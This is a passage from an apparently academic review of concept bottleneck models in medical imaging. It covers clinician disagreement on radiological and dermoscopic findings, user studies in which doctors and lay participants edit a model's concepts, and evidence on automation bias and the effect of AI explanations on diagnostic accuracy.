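In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues (2026) compared three independent readings of 240 chest X-rays from a Kenyan hospital. Two lung physicians produced one reading together, and an American and a Kenyan radiologist produced one each. Kappa was 0.68 for a collapsed lung, 0.60 for fluid around the lung and 0.51 for infiltrates (abnormal shadows in the lung), but only 0.31 for cavities and 0.16 for enlarged lymph nodes. The readers agreed about cavities in 82 per cent of the images despite the low kappa, so this is another finding for which raw agreement overstates the readers' reliability. The figures were probably lower because the readers saw tablet photographs of X-ray films and, for some findings, could answer "possible" as well as yes or no.

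Clinicians can agree well on a finding in one study and poorly on the same finding in another. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis*, two radiologists at an Indian hospital reached a kappa of 0.79 for cavities on 60 X-rays, compared with 0.31 in Kenya. The same two radiologists reached only 0.31 for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. In *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia*, readers who had first passed a test reached 0.50 for consolidation on the main panel and 0.61 on the panel that settled disputes. Agreement depends on the patients, the images, the answer options and the readers' training, so a hospital cannot look up a clinician's error rate for "cavity" and enter it into a model.

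CT scans show more detail, but agreement still varies by finding. In *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for cavities in lung lesions, 0.51 for spiculation (a spiky edge) and 0.27 for lobulation (a scalloped edge). Ma and Gilhuijs simulated corrections on LIDC-IDRI, a lung-nodule dataset that also records spiculation and lobulation. Their largest gain was on this dataset, in a domain where radiologists may often disagree with the recorded value.

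### Is a finding easier to judge than the disease?

Concept interventions make sense if clinicians can judge findings more reliably than diagnoses. If the diagnosis were easier to judge, clinicians could simply give that instead. Evidence from dermoscopy mostly goes against this assumption. In *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (2003), 40 experienced dermoscopists evaluated 108 lesions over the internet. Their agreement was fair to good for every diagnostic method but poor for most of the individual criteria those methods rely on. The two Indian radiologists also agreed more on the diagnosis, with a kappa of 0.83 on whether an X-ray suggested tuberculosis and 0.31 on consolidation.

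Other results support the assumption for particular findings. The Indian radiologists agreed less on whether an X-ray was abnormal (0.45) than on cavities or scarring. In the CT study, kappa was 0.44 for the readers' overall classification of the lesion, lower than for cavities and spiculation but higher than for lobulation. Some diagnoses are hard even when specialists examine tissue under a microscope. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, kappa was 0.70 across all diagnoses but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma. The 14 specialists in *Diagnostic concordance of dermatopathology and PCR in differentiating eczema from psoriasis* also varied substantially when they examined 73 tissue samples. Findings are therefore not always easier to agree on than diagnoses, and the designer of a CBM would have to compare agreement on each concept with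 agreement on the diagnosis.

Carrera and colleagues discuss one reason why experts can agree on a diagnosis without agreeing on its signs. An experienced reader may recognise a melanoma from its overall impression and then look for criteria that fit. Her corrections to a model would then be influenced by her diagnosis. If she reports streaks because she suspects melanoma, the model raises its estimate of the risk and appears to confirm her suspicion independently. To limit this effect, Carrera and colleagues asked participants about features and not for a diagnosis, but participants could still have formed one.

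The same study is a rare test of a bottleneck made entirely of human judgements. Dermatologists use checklists that add up features to decide whether a mole is suspicious, much like a handwritten label predictor. Carrera and colleagues applied six checklists to the features that at least half of the participants had reported for each mole. The AUCs were between 0.60 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. The seven-point checklist identified 70.6 per cent of the melanomas and correctly cleared 57.5 per cent of the harmless moles. The images included few obviously harmless moles, so these results are worse than those of ordinary practice. Even so, diagnosis from these concepts was not accurate after pooling the answers of about a dozen readers per mole.

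Clinicians agreed more on broad impressions than on specific structures. "Marked architectural disorder", a chaotic look to the mole, had an ICC of 0.43, and moles with it had 6.6 times the odds of melanoma of moles without it. For streaks, the ICC was 0.21 and the odds ratio 1.5. A CBM could use disorder as a concept, but "the mole looks chaotic" explains less than "streaks at the edge", and judging it is close to making the diagnosis. Mammography has the same problem. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) points out that the BI-RADS categories radiologists assign to breast images are assessments of cancer risk, although CBMs can treat them as intermediate concepts.

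### Why readers disagree

Some disagreement comes from the image itself. In *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*, 20 raters scored how visible the same structures were through different dermatoscopes. The estimated chance of a high rating was 60.5 per cent with the best dermatoscope and 13.9 per cent with the worst. Doubt about a feature that the image doesn't show is aleatoric, so more expertise or a second reader of the same image would not reduce it much.

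Vague definitions cause a different kind of disagreement. In the study by Liopyris and colleagues, the experts all agreed that the example images showed a pigment network, but agreement on its type ranged from 38 per cent for "broadened" to 86 per cent for "typical". Pairs of experts often labelled overlapping areas of the same mole "typical" and "atypical", although the first suggests a harmless mole and the second a melanoma. All the experts had more than ten years of experience, so more experience is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. The researchers had given them no definitions, and shared definitions with reference images might help. Merging the types into one concept, "network", would make the answers reliable but remove the distinction that matters for the diagnosis.

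Readers can also share a definition but apply different thresholds. In the 2003 consensus study, dermoscopists agreed well with their own earlier answers but poorly with each other's, which suggests stable personal standards more than carelessness. In *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis*, three readers graded dust-related lung disease in 576 gold miners. One put 16.5 per cent of the X-rays in category 1 and 14.4 per cent in category 2, substantially more than the other two did. Comparing readers can reveal such a difference, but not whose threshold is right. If a reader's threshold is stable, however, a model can allow for it with a confusion matrix like the one Kerrigan and colleagues used.

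Training affects agreement on some tasks. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* compared hospitals' grades for lung cancer screening scans with those of a thoracic radiologist. Kappa was 0.82 for a specialist hospital but only 0.28 for non-specialist hospitals. A more expert second reader would help with this kind of task. Less experienced readers may also need different answer options. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, novice radiologists used the vague label "decreased translucency" in 31 to 51 cases each, and experienced radiologists never used it. A CBM that offers only specific concepts would force the novices to guess. Experience did not remove every difference. One experienced radiologist reported atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) in 50 cases, while the others reported it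 in 9 to 25.

A second reader catches slips more easily than other errors, because two people seldom overlook the same thing by accident. When 11 of the trained readers of children's X-rays reread a set of reference images months later, their answers about consolidation matched their earlier ones in 91 per cent of cases on average. The remaining 9 per cent is a rough upper limit on the rate of slips, because it also includes borderline images.

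### What clinicians' confidence is worth

Most of these studies recorded only whether a reader thought a finding was present, so they cannot show how well calibrated clinicians are. The images collected by Liopyris and colleagues come closest, because the experts who submitted them had to have "absolute confidence" that the feature was present. On average across the 31 features in their results, about 3.4 of the five readers (68 per cent) marked the feature that the image was submitted to show. The average was 4.4 readers for the blue-white veil and 0.9 for branched streaks. The 76 per cent agreement on branched streaks, the highest of the three kinds in the table above, was therefore mostly agreement that they were absent.

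One expert's certainty was a poor guide to what colleagues would report, yet a hard intervention treats that certainty as final. The submitting experts were not necessarily overconfident. They might have been right, and a reader might have overlooked one feature out of 31 or chosen a neighbouring term.

Clinicians' doubts can contain information about the disease. When participants in the study by Carrera and colleagues answered that they could not determine whether a mole's outline was symmetrical, the odds of melanoma were 6.3 times as high as for a fully symmetrical outline, compared with 3.2 times for a clearly asymmetrical one. They gave this answer only 68 times in about 5,600 evaluations, so the 6.3 figure is imprecise. Still, a CBM that recorded the answer as 0.5 would treat the mole as halfway between symmetrical and asymmetrical and lose the sign of higher risk. Response times may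 also indicate unstated doubt. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, both experts and untrained participants took longer over more difficult lesions.

### Whose judgement the datasets record

Concept datasets usually reduce this disagreement to a single value per finding. For example, in *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which covers a wide range of skin diseases, two dermatologists chose 48 concepts, and one dermatologist with six years of experience labelled each image. A second dermatologist reviewed the labels of 323 images and agreed with 1,056 of 1,082 (97.6 per cent). This reviewer saw the concepts already marked as present, so the check could find wrongly added concepts but not missing ones.

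As a second check, two more dermatologists independently labelled up to 956 images, and their answers matched SkinCon's 94 per cent of the time. The images have about three of the 48 concepts on average, so if the 94 per cent includes agreement on absent concepts, a dermatologist who marked nothing would have scored about the same. Daneshjou and colleagues do not report a kappa or describe a procedure for settling disagreements. They acknowledge that size is hard to judge from a photograph, although several concepts depend on whether a lesion is larger than one centimetre.

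The seven concepts in Derm7pt are the criteria of the seven-point checklist. The dataset gives one value per criterion, so it does not show how much experts might disagree. *Measuring What Matters* classes the concepts in SkinCon, Derm7pt and CheXpert as subjective, and lists annotation errors or uncertainty as a problem in SkinCon and CheXpert.

CheXpert's labels come from radiology reports. Thapa and colleagues also took the ten concepts for their CheXpert experiment from the reports, by searching for set phrases and excluding negated ones. A radiologist writes a report to answer a doctor's question and may leave out a finding that seems unimportant. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, warn of the same problem with skin concepts taken from captions, where a feature nobody mentioned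 can be recorded as absent.

Simulated corrections copy these labels, including the annotators' thresholds and omissions, which can affect some patients more than others. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared SkinCon's labels for light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that an image was labelled with "erythema", or redness, were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the annotator probably missed some of it. Labels for papules and scaling, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

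A concept model trained on these labels learned the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25, although it was not given the patients' skin tone. Li and colleagues could not establish which labels were wrong. They compared the labels with captions that other dermatologists had checked, but the result was inconclusive, and those dermatologists had seen the same photographs.

Li and colleagues tested three automatic methods for detecting label errors on images where a caption mentioned erythema and SkinCon did not. All three did worse than a rule based only on how often SkinCon records erythema for each disease, without using the image. One method was about three to four times as likely to flag a "present" label for erythema as an error on dark skin as on light skin, so acting on its flags could have removed correct labels.

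Suppose a model correctly gives erythema a probability of 0.8 on dark skin, but the annotator missed the erythema. A simulated intervention replaces the model's value with the annotator's label of 0, and the researchers count this as correcting an error. A dermatologist working from the same photograph may make the same change.

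## Studies in which people corrected a model's concepts

Jack Furby and colleagues also used photographs from SkinCon, in an experiment where doctors edited a model's concepts. They describe it in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, along with a larger experiment on the card game Blackjack.

### Twelve doctors and ten photographs

The 12 participants were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. For each of ten photographs, they decided whether the patient had a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM using the 22 SkinCon concepts that occur in at least 50 images provided a second opinion. It correctly classified 88.5 per cent of its test images but only seven of the ten study photographs. The screen showed its classification and a scrollable list of concepts, each with a slider. Moving a slider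 immediately updated the classification. Half of the doctors also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction.

Twelve doctors each read ten photographs, for a total of 120 readings. Seven of the doctors made 93 interventions, spread over 32 readings, and two of them made almost 60 of the 93. Only 14 interventions changed the model's decision. The edited concepts mostly matched SkinCon's labels at least as well as the model's own predictions did, but the model's decisions were about as accurate after one to three interventions as after none, and tended to get worse with more.

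Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the doctors rely on different concepts. This is plausible, since the researchers chose the 22 concepts for how often they occur, not for their relevance to melanoma. Another possible reason is that some edits counted as errors were right, since one dermatologist supplied most of SkinCon's labels. The doctors also made some edits as experiments, not as corrections.

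The seven doctors who intervened got 55 of their own 70 diagnoses right (78.6 per cent), and the five who did not got 39 of 50 right (78.0 per cent; p = 0.46). One more mistake among the seven would have put them behind. Both groups recognised about 88 per cent of the melanomas and 68 per cent of the harmless growths. Together the doctors did better than the model, which was right 70 per cent of the time, but every group worked with the model, so the doctors might have done equally well without it.

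### Does intervening reduce over-trust?

Furby and colleagues also counted how often a doctor's diagnosis matched the model's first decision, before anyone moved a slider. The two matched in 65.6 per cent of readings with an intervention and 81.8 per cent of those without. The model was right on 70 per cent of the photographs, so they conclude that doctors who did not intervene trusted it too much, and that intervening brought doctors' trust closer to the level its accuracy justified.

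The reverse explanation, that disagreement leads to intervention, fits the figures equally well. A doctor who already thinks the model is wrong has a reason to look through its concepts, while one who agrees can go on to the next photograph. The study cannot separate the two explanations because the doctors chose when to intervene and did not record a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

The comparison with 70 per cent is also doubtful. The model was right in 84 of the 120 readings, but its accuracy may have differed between readings with and without interventions. If it was right in only half of the 32 readings with an intervention, it was right in 68 of the other 88, or 77 per cent, and agreeing with it 82 per cent of the time would hardly be excessive. An agreement rate of 70 per cent also does not show that trust is well placed. If the model was right about seven of ten patients, a doctor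 who rejected three of its correct decisions and accepted everything else would agree with it 70 per cent of the time but misdiagnose six patients.

The difference in agreement had a one-sided p-value of 0.03. A t-test gives this value if it treats all 120 readings as independent, although they came from 12 people. The two-sided value would be 0.06.

In Furby and colleagues' study, doctors' agreement with the model's final decision was 65.6 per cent, the same as before the interventions. The paper reports that agreement rose to 78.1 per cent, but this figure counts a match with any decision the model displayed for that photograph, before or after the edits. There were only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor automatically scored a match whenever the model changed its decision.

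### Blackjack with an accurate and an inaccurate model

In the other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack, the first alone and the rest with a CBM that suggested moves. Its concepts described the cards, for example the player's total and the dealer's first card. The researchers scored each move against a published strategy, so luck did not affect the results.

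Half of the participants had a model that chose the right move for 98.9 per cent of its test images. The other half had one that was right for 81.3 per cent, because the researchers had trained it on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. The models' concept accuracies were much closer, at 99.8 and 96.4 per cent, so a few wrong concepts caused many wrong moves. At one point the paper gives the concept accuracies as the accuracy of the models' decisions, which makes the weaker model look far better than it was.

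The table shows the percentage of correct moves, averaged over participants. Each combination of model and screen had 13 participants, and the last four rows split participants by whether they edited any concepts.

| What the screen offered | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Editable concepts, person edited | 83.8 | 84.3 |
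| Editable concepts, person did not edit | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, person edited | 83.4 | 86.6 |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, person did not edit | 83.4 | 83.5 |

When the model was inaccurate, people who edited concepts did better than those who could have but didn't, but when it was accurate they did no better or slightly worse. This would be expected if editing helps only when there are errors to correct, but the groups were tiny and people chose for themselves whether to edit. Across both models, the advantage of editing was not statistically significant. The paper must have swapped the labels on its summary rows. They give 83.3 per cent for people who edited and 84.7 for the others, yet all four groups who edited scored at least 83.4.

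Showing people the concepts without letting them edit them improved accuracy compared with showing only the move (p = 0.042, one-sided). All groups also did better than the 74.4 per cent that participants scored without a model, but participants always played the game without a model first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

Furby and colleagues warn that editing can lead to over-trust, because it increased agreement with the model without making users of the accurate model play better. However, those users trusted the model too little, since they scored only 83 to 91 per cent and would have been right about 99 per cent of the time if they had followed every suggestion.

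The Blackjack players also differed from the doctors in when they intervened. They agreed with the model's first suggestion on 76.7 per cent of the moves where they edited concepts and 77.1 per cent of the others, so disagreement does not seem to have prompted their edits. After the edits, they agreed with 83.3 per cent of the model's final suggestions. The paper attributes the difference to expertise, since dermatologists can rely on their own judgement, while an unsure player may follow the model.

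### Correcting an error and trying something out

A person may move a slider to see how the prediction changes, without believing the new value. For example, a dermatologist could set streaks to 1, see the predicted risk of melanoma rise, and move the slider back. She now knows that the prediction depends on whether there are streaks, and may look at the mole again, even though she hasn't corrected any of the model's concepts.

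Furby and colleagues tried to separate error correction from other uses of interventions. They counted an intervention as error correction if the person changed the concept only once for that image and set it to at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. They called everything else "feature adjustment", which covers exploration and uncertainty. By this rule, the doctors made 48 corrections and 45 adjustments. Blackjack players with the accurate model, who had almost nothing to correct, made 11 corrections and 73 adjustments. Those with the inaccurate model made 72 corrections and 87 adjustments.

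The rule is based on slider positions rather than intentions, so it will misclassify some edits. A doctor who enters 0.7 because she is 70 per cent sure of a finding is reporting her honest belief, but is classed with people who are playing with the slider. Someone who sets a concept to 1 out of curiosity and leaves it there is counted as correcting an error. The 45 adjustments may therefore include some of the soft interventions that Collins and colleagues wanted people to be able to make, but nobody can tell how many.

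Standard intervention curves plot the model's accuracy against the number of concepts replaced, so a false value that someone enters on purpose to explore the model looks like a bad correction on the curve. In the Blackjack study, concept recall (the share of present concepts marked as present) fell over the first few edits to the accurate model and recovered from the fourth edit onward. Furby and colleagues interpret this as players exploring first and correcting afterwards. The curves also measure only the model's decisions, whereas a clinic needs to know whether the clinician's decisions improved.

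Experienced clinicians may explore more than beginners. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), screen recordings of 12 clinicians suggest that senior clinicians probed the data to test the model's logic, which the paper calls "adversarial verification". Junior clinicians relied more on the system's ready-made summary. Only three of the 12 were junior, so this difference is still mostly a hypothesis.

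### Editing compared with only seeing the concepts

Researchers have to choose at random who can edit a model's concepts to find out whether editing itself helps. Alessandro Bogani, Nicola Debole and colleagues did this with 705 members of the public in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Everyone judged ten items, and the model classified eight correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

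| Task | No support | Model's decision | Decision and six concepts | Decision and six editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

Being able to edit the concepts made no significant difference compared with only seeing them. About a third of the people who could edit never did. When these people were excluded, accuracy with editable concepts on the sparrows rose to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent with the decision alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who edited may have been more motivated, but consider this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because excluding people who never edited did not help much with the emails. However, motivation could matter more for unfamiliar birds than for emails.

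For the sparrows, a simulated expert who made no mistakes would have raised the model's accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent, because the label predictor classified all 59 test photographs correctly when given the recorded concept values. This ceiling is unusually high because the researchers had chosen concepts on which the two species differ, but it is still well above the 83 per cent reached with people's corrections.

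Participants were no more accurate on emails where they edited a concept (82 per cent) than on the others (83 per cent). Bogani and colleagues suggest that the concepts were too vague and the task too familiar. A simpler explanation is that using the true concept values raised the model's accuracy on its full test set only from 92.3 to about 93 per cent, so even perfect corrections would have made almost no difference on average.

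Participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, at 33 versus 5 per cent for sparrows and 22 versus 9 per cent for emails. Because most concepts were already right, these rates still imply many unnecessary edits. If one of the six concepts is wrong, the sparrow figures give an average of 0.33 edits to the wrong concept and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the right ones, so about four in ten edits are unnecessary. For emails the share is about two thirds. Some of these edits were probably exploration, since the instructions invited participants to test the model as well as correct it. Others may reflect unclear definitions, since two of the researchers who labelled the items themselves agreed on 90 per cent of the sparrow concepts but only 74 per cent of the email concepts.

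Letting people edit a model's concepts may make them less likely to reject a correct decision. When the model classified a sparrow correctly but showed wrong concepts, people who could not edit tended to reject its decision more often as the number of wrong concepts grew, while people who could edit did not. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042) and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense that people have less reason to reject a decision when they can fix a wrong concept and see that the decision stays the same.

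The interface also avoided one problem seen with simulated experts, that merely confirming a finding could change the decision. A click switched a concept to the opposite extreme, and a second click restored the model's original value, so participants who agreed with a finding had no way to overwrite it. The drawback was that participants could not express doubt.

### Eye tumours and other designs

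In *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave eight ophthalmologists in Beijing a CBM that distinguishes three kinds of tumour at the back of the eye. The doctors saw the model's highest-scoring concepts and could adjust the scores. This work predates the studies that Furby and colleagues describe as the first on how people interact with CBMs in a joint task.

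With the model, the average accuracy of the six junior doctors rose from 51.9 to 65.5 per cent. The two senior doctors stayed at 91.4 per cent. The paper's headline figure, a 42 per cent improvement for juniors, is the relative rise in their F1 score, from 38.5 to 54.7 per cent. The model alone scored 91.0 per cent, so the juniors would have been far more accurate if they had always accepted its diagnosis.

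Wu and colleagues do not report how many scores the doctors changed, or compare the effect of editing the concepts with that of only seeing them. The doctors also made their assisted diagnoses after their unaided ones, so a second look may account for part of the gain. The model made many errors for the doctors to correct, as only about 54 per cent of its ten highest-scoring concepts matched experts' annotations.

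Other designs require less work from the doctor. Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, argue that setting a value for every concept would be too much work. With their model, a doctor can reject a concept, which sets its score to zero, or draw boxes around regions of the image that the model should use or ignore. Rejecting a concept takes a single judgement, but a doctor who sees a finding the model has missed cannot enter it directly and can only mark where it is. An earlier study, reviewed by Furby and colleagues, gives some reason for caution about this kind of guidance. People who could choose which part of an image a model focused on were right 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.6 per cent for people with fixed predictions.

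Editing worked better in a document recommendation system, also reviewed by Furby and colleagues. When users changed the concepts that described their interests, the recommendations became 20 to 47 per cent more accurate. These users were close to being oracles because they knew their own interests better than any model, whereas a dermatologist can more easily be wrong about whether a mole has streaks.

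### What samples this small can show

The difference of 0.6 points between the doctors who intervened and those who did not has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 points worse to 12 points better. The result is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect, so "no significant improvement" is not evidence that corrections are useless. If doctors vary as much as these did, a study would need roughly 50 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. It would also have to assign doctors to the groups at random, since a larger sample does not remove the effect of doctors choosing when to intervene. Even Bogani and colleagues, with about 86 people per group, could have missed a difference of around 5 points between editable and fixed concepts.

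The study also used only ten skin photographs. The model was wrong on just three of them, so all the study's evidence on doctors correcting a wrong decision comes from those three. Having more doctors look at the same photographs would not solve this.

A simulated expert answers every query, but some people edit nothing. Five of the 12 dermatology participants made no edits, as did 29 of the 52 Blackjack players who could edit and about 35 per cent of the people in each of Bogani and colleagues' experiments. The studies are small, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the pattern appears in four different tasks and with both sliders and buttons.

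## How AI output changes clinicians' judgement, and what that does to oversight

In the editing studies, people saw the model's concept values before they gave their own. This suits an interface built for corrections, but it makes the person a weaker check on the model. A dermatologist who reads "streaks: 0.1" looks at the mole with that number in mind. If she leaves the value alone, the record shows that she and the model agree, although her judgement may partly reflect the model's value.

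Suppose a clinician working alone recognises streaks in 80 per cent of the moles that have them. If the model missed the streaks in ten moles, she would find them in eight. If she changes her mind about three of these after seeing the model's low value for streaks, she finds five. A test of her unaided accuracy would therefore overstate how many of the model's errors she catches. Using that accuracy would also skew the results of any method that combines her judgement with the model's as if the two were independent.

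### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that it causes. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a clinician leaves a CBM's score of 0.1 unchanged for a finding that is present. In a commission error, the person adopts a wrong output, such as a score of 0.9 for a finding that is absent.

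Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. It can shift a judgement even when the person does not accept the machine's answer. A common measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a dermatologist would put the chance of streaks at 80 per cent on her own, but settles on 45 per cent after seeing the model's estimate of 10 per cent. She has moved halfway towards the model's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. It becomes harmful when people weight wrong advice nearly as heavily as right advice.

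Clinicians also make the opposite error of rejecting correct output. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight French pathologists to read 115 throat biopsies with and without a model, at least two weeks apart. In 15 readings, the model correctly identified an invasive cancer but the pathologist downgraded it to a precancerous lesion. The model's confidence was high in 12 of these. Even so, the model helped overall, since the reported detection rates imply that the pathologists missed cancer in 54 of 312 readings without it and in 35 with it.

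### Experiments with wrong advice

Concern about wrong advice predates current AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. In the best-known recent experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

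In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some marks pointed to harmless variations in the blood vessels. The table shows both results by experience, in per cent.

| Measure | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | 79.7 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
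| Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | 19.8 | 24.8 | 45.5 |
| Scans with a false mark called normal, read without AI | 63.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Scans with a false mark called normal, read with AI | 23.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

Wrong AI suggestions misled experienced readers less in both studies, but only the very experienced aneurysm readers appeared unaffected, and their figures come from 30 readings. The mammography result is a better measure of how much AI can sway radiologists than of the risk in everyday practice. Researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to a case that radiologists would normally read correctly, whereas a real model's errors may fall mostly on cases that radiologists also find hard.

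Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with a working model's estimates on screen, including its natural errors, along with the cells it had detected and example images. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

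The estimate is used to decide whether a sample has the 25 per cent of tumour cells needed for a genetic test. In 38 of 560 readings, an expert who had been on the right side of that threshold followed the model to the wrong side, while 29 readings changed from wrong to right because the expert followed the model. Switching sides to agree with the model therefore lost more correct answers than it gained, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average.

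Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. This rate is a share of all readings, including those where the model was right, so the risk is higher when an expert who is right sees a wrong prediction. But nobody repeated the task without the model, and some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on a second reading anyway.

In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Time pressure did not increase the number of harmful switches, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence after seeing the output is a poor sign of independent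 judgement.

Wrong advice may also mislead clinicians more often on difficult cases. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a 2020 study of liver cancer, pathologists classified 76 per cent of the hardest cases correctly without help. With help, they classified 94.7 per cent correctly when the model was right and 31.0 per cent when it was wrong. For easier cases, the figures were 91.7 per cent without help, 98.2 per cent when the model was right and 65.4 per cent when it was wrong. Some of the fall to 31.0 per cent may not be due to the advice, because the cases the model got wrong could also have been the hardest for people.

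### Do displayed findings expose errors?

The argument for showing concepts is that they give the clinician something to check. A clinician shown only "melanoma, 69 per cent" can only accept or doubt it as a whole. If the screen also shows "streaks present", the dermatologist can look for the streaks, find that they are hairs, and reject the conclusion. A CBM should be better suited to this kind of checking than a system that writes its explanation afterwards, because its decision depends on the displayed values.

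The argument against showing them is that naming a finding leads people to see it. Even experts agree poorly on many findings, which leaves room for suggestion. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, describe a harmless mole that their model classified as melanoma. A language model then wrote a justification that cited, among other signs, a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Such texts usually applied real criteria to features that were only partly present. This is harder to recognise as an error than an invented sign, which was rare.

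Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to judge whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma. Participants saw a model's prediction, which was wrong for two of the images, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. When the model was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with written explanations and 8.6 with the bare prediction. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with written explanations and 14.6 with the bare prediction. Written explanations therefore made people follow the model more in both cases. At these rates, they give higher average accuracy than the bare prediction if the model is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, but people who receive wrong advice do worse with them.

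In the same study, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. AI support raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice barely lowered it, whichever kind of explanation came with the advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them, but the physicians named the right disease only 11.5 per cent of the time without help, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that training helps.

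Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that explanations help, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model. Compared with no AI, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A diagnosis alone raised it by 5.0 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers believe the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors.

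Their data on wrong diagnoses do not support this explanation well. Radiologists followed 30.4 per cent of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0 and 30.6 per cent of the wrong ones in the bare format. The reasoning prompt also raised GPT-4's own accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. On cases where all formats were right or all were wrong, reasoning had no significant advantage, although another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured it. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses misled radiologists far more often. When its first entry was wrong, they followed it 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. A screen full of concepts might have a similar effect, but nobody in these studies tested that.

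Explanations closer to a CBM's concepts have improved diagnostic accuracy slightly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of moles. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that gave explanations in dermatological terms than with one that gave none. This average does not show whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes or followed more of its correct answers. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues that separated the two. Experts who saw highlighted image regions were more likely both to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

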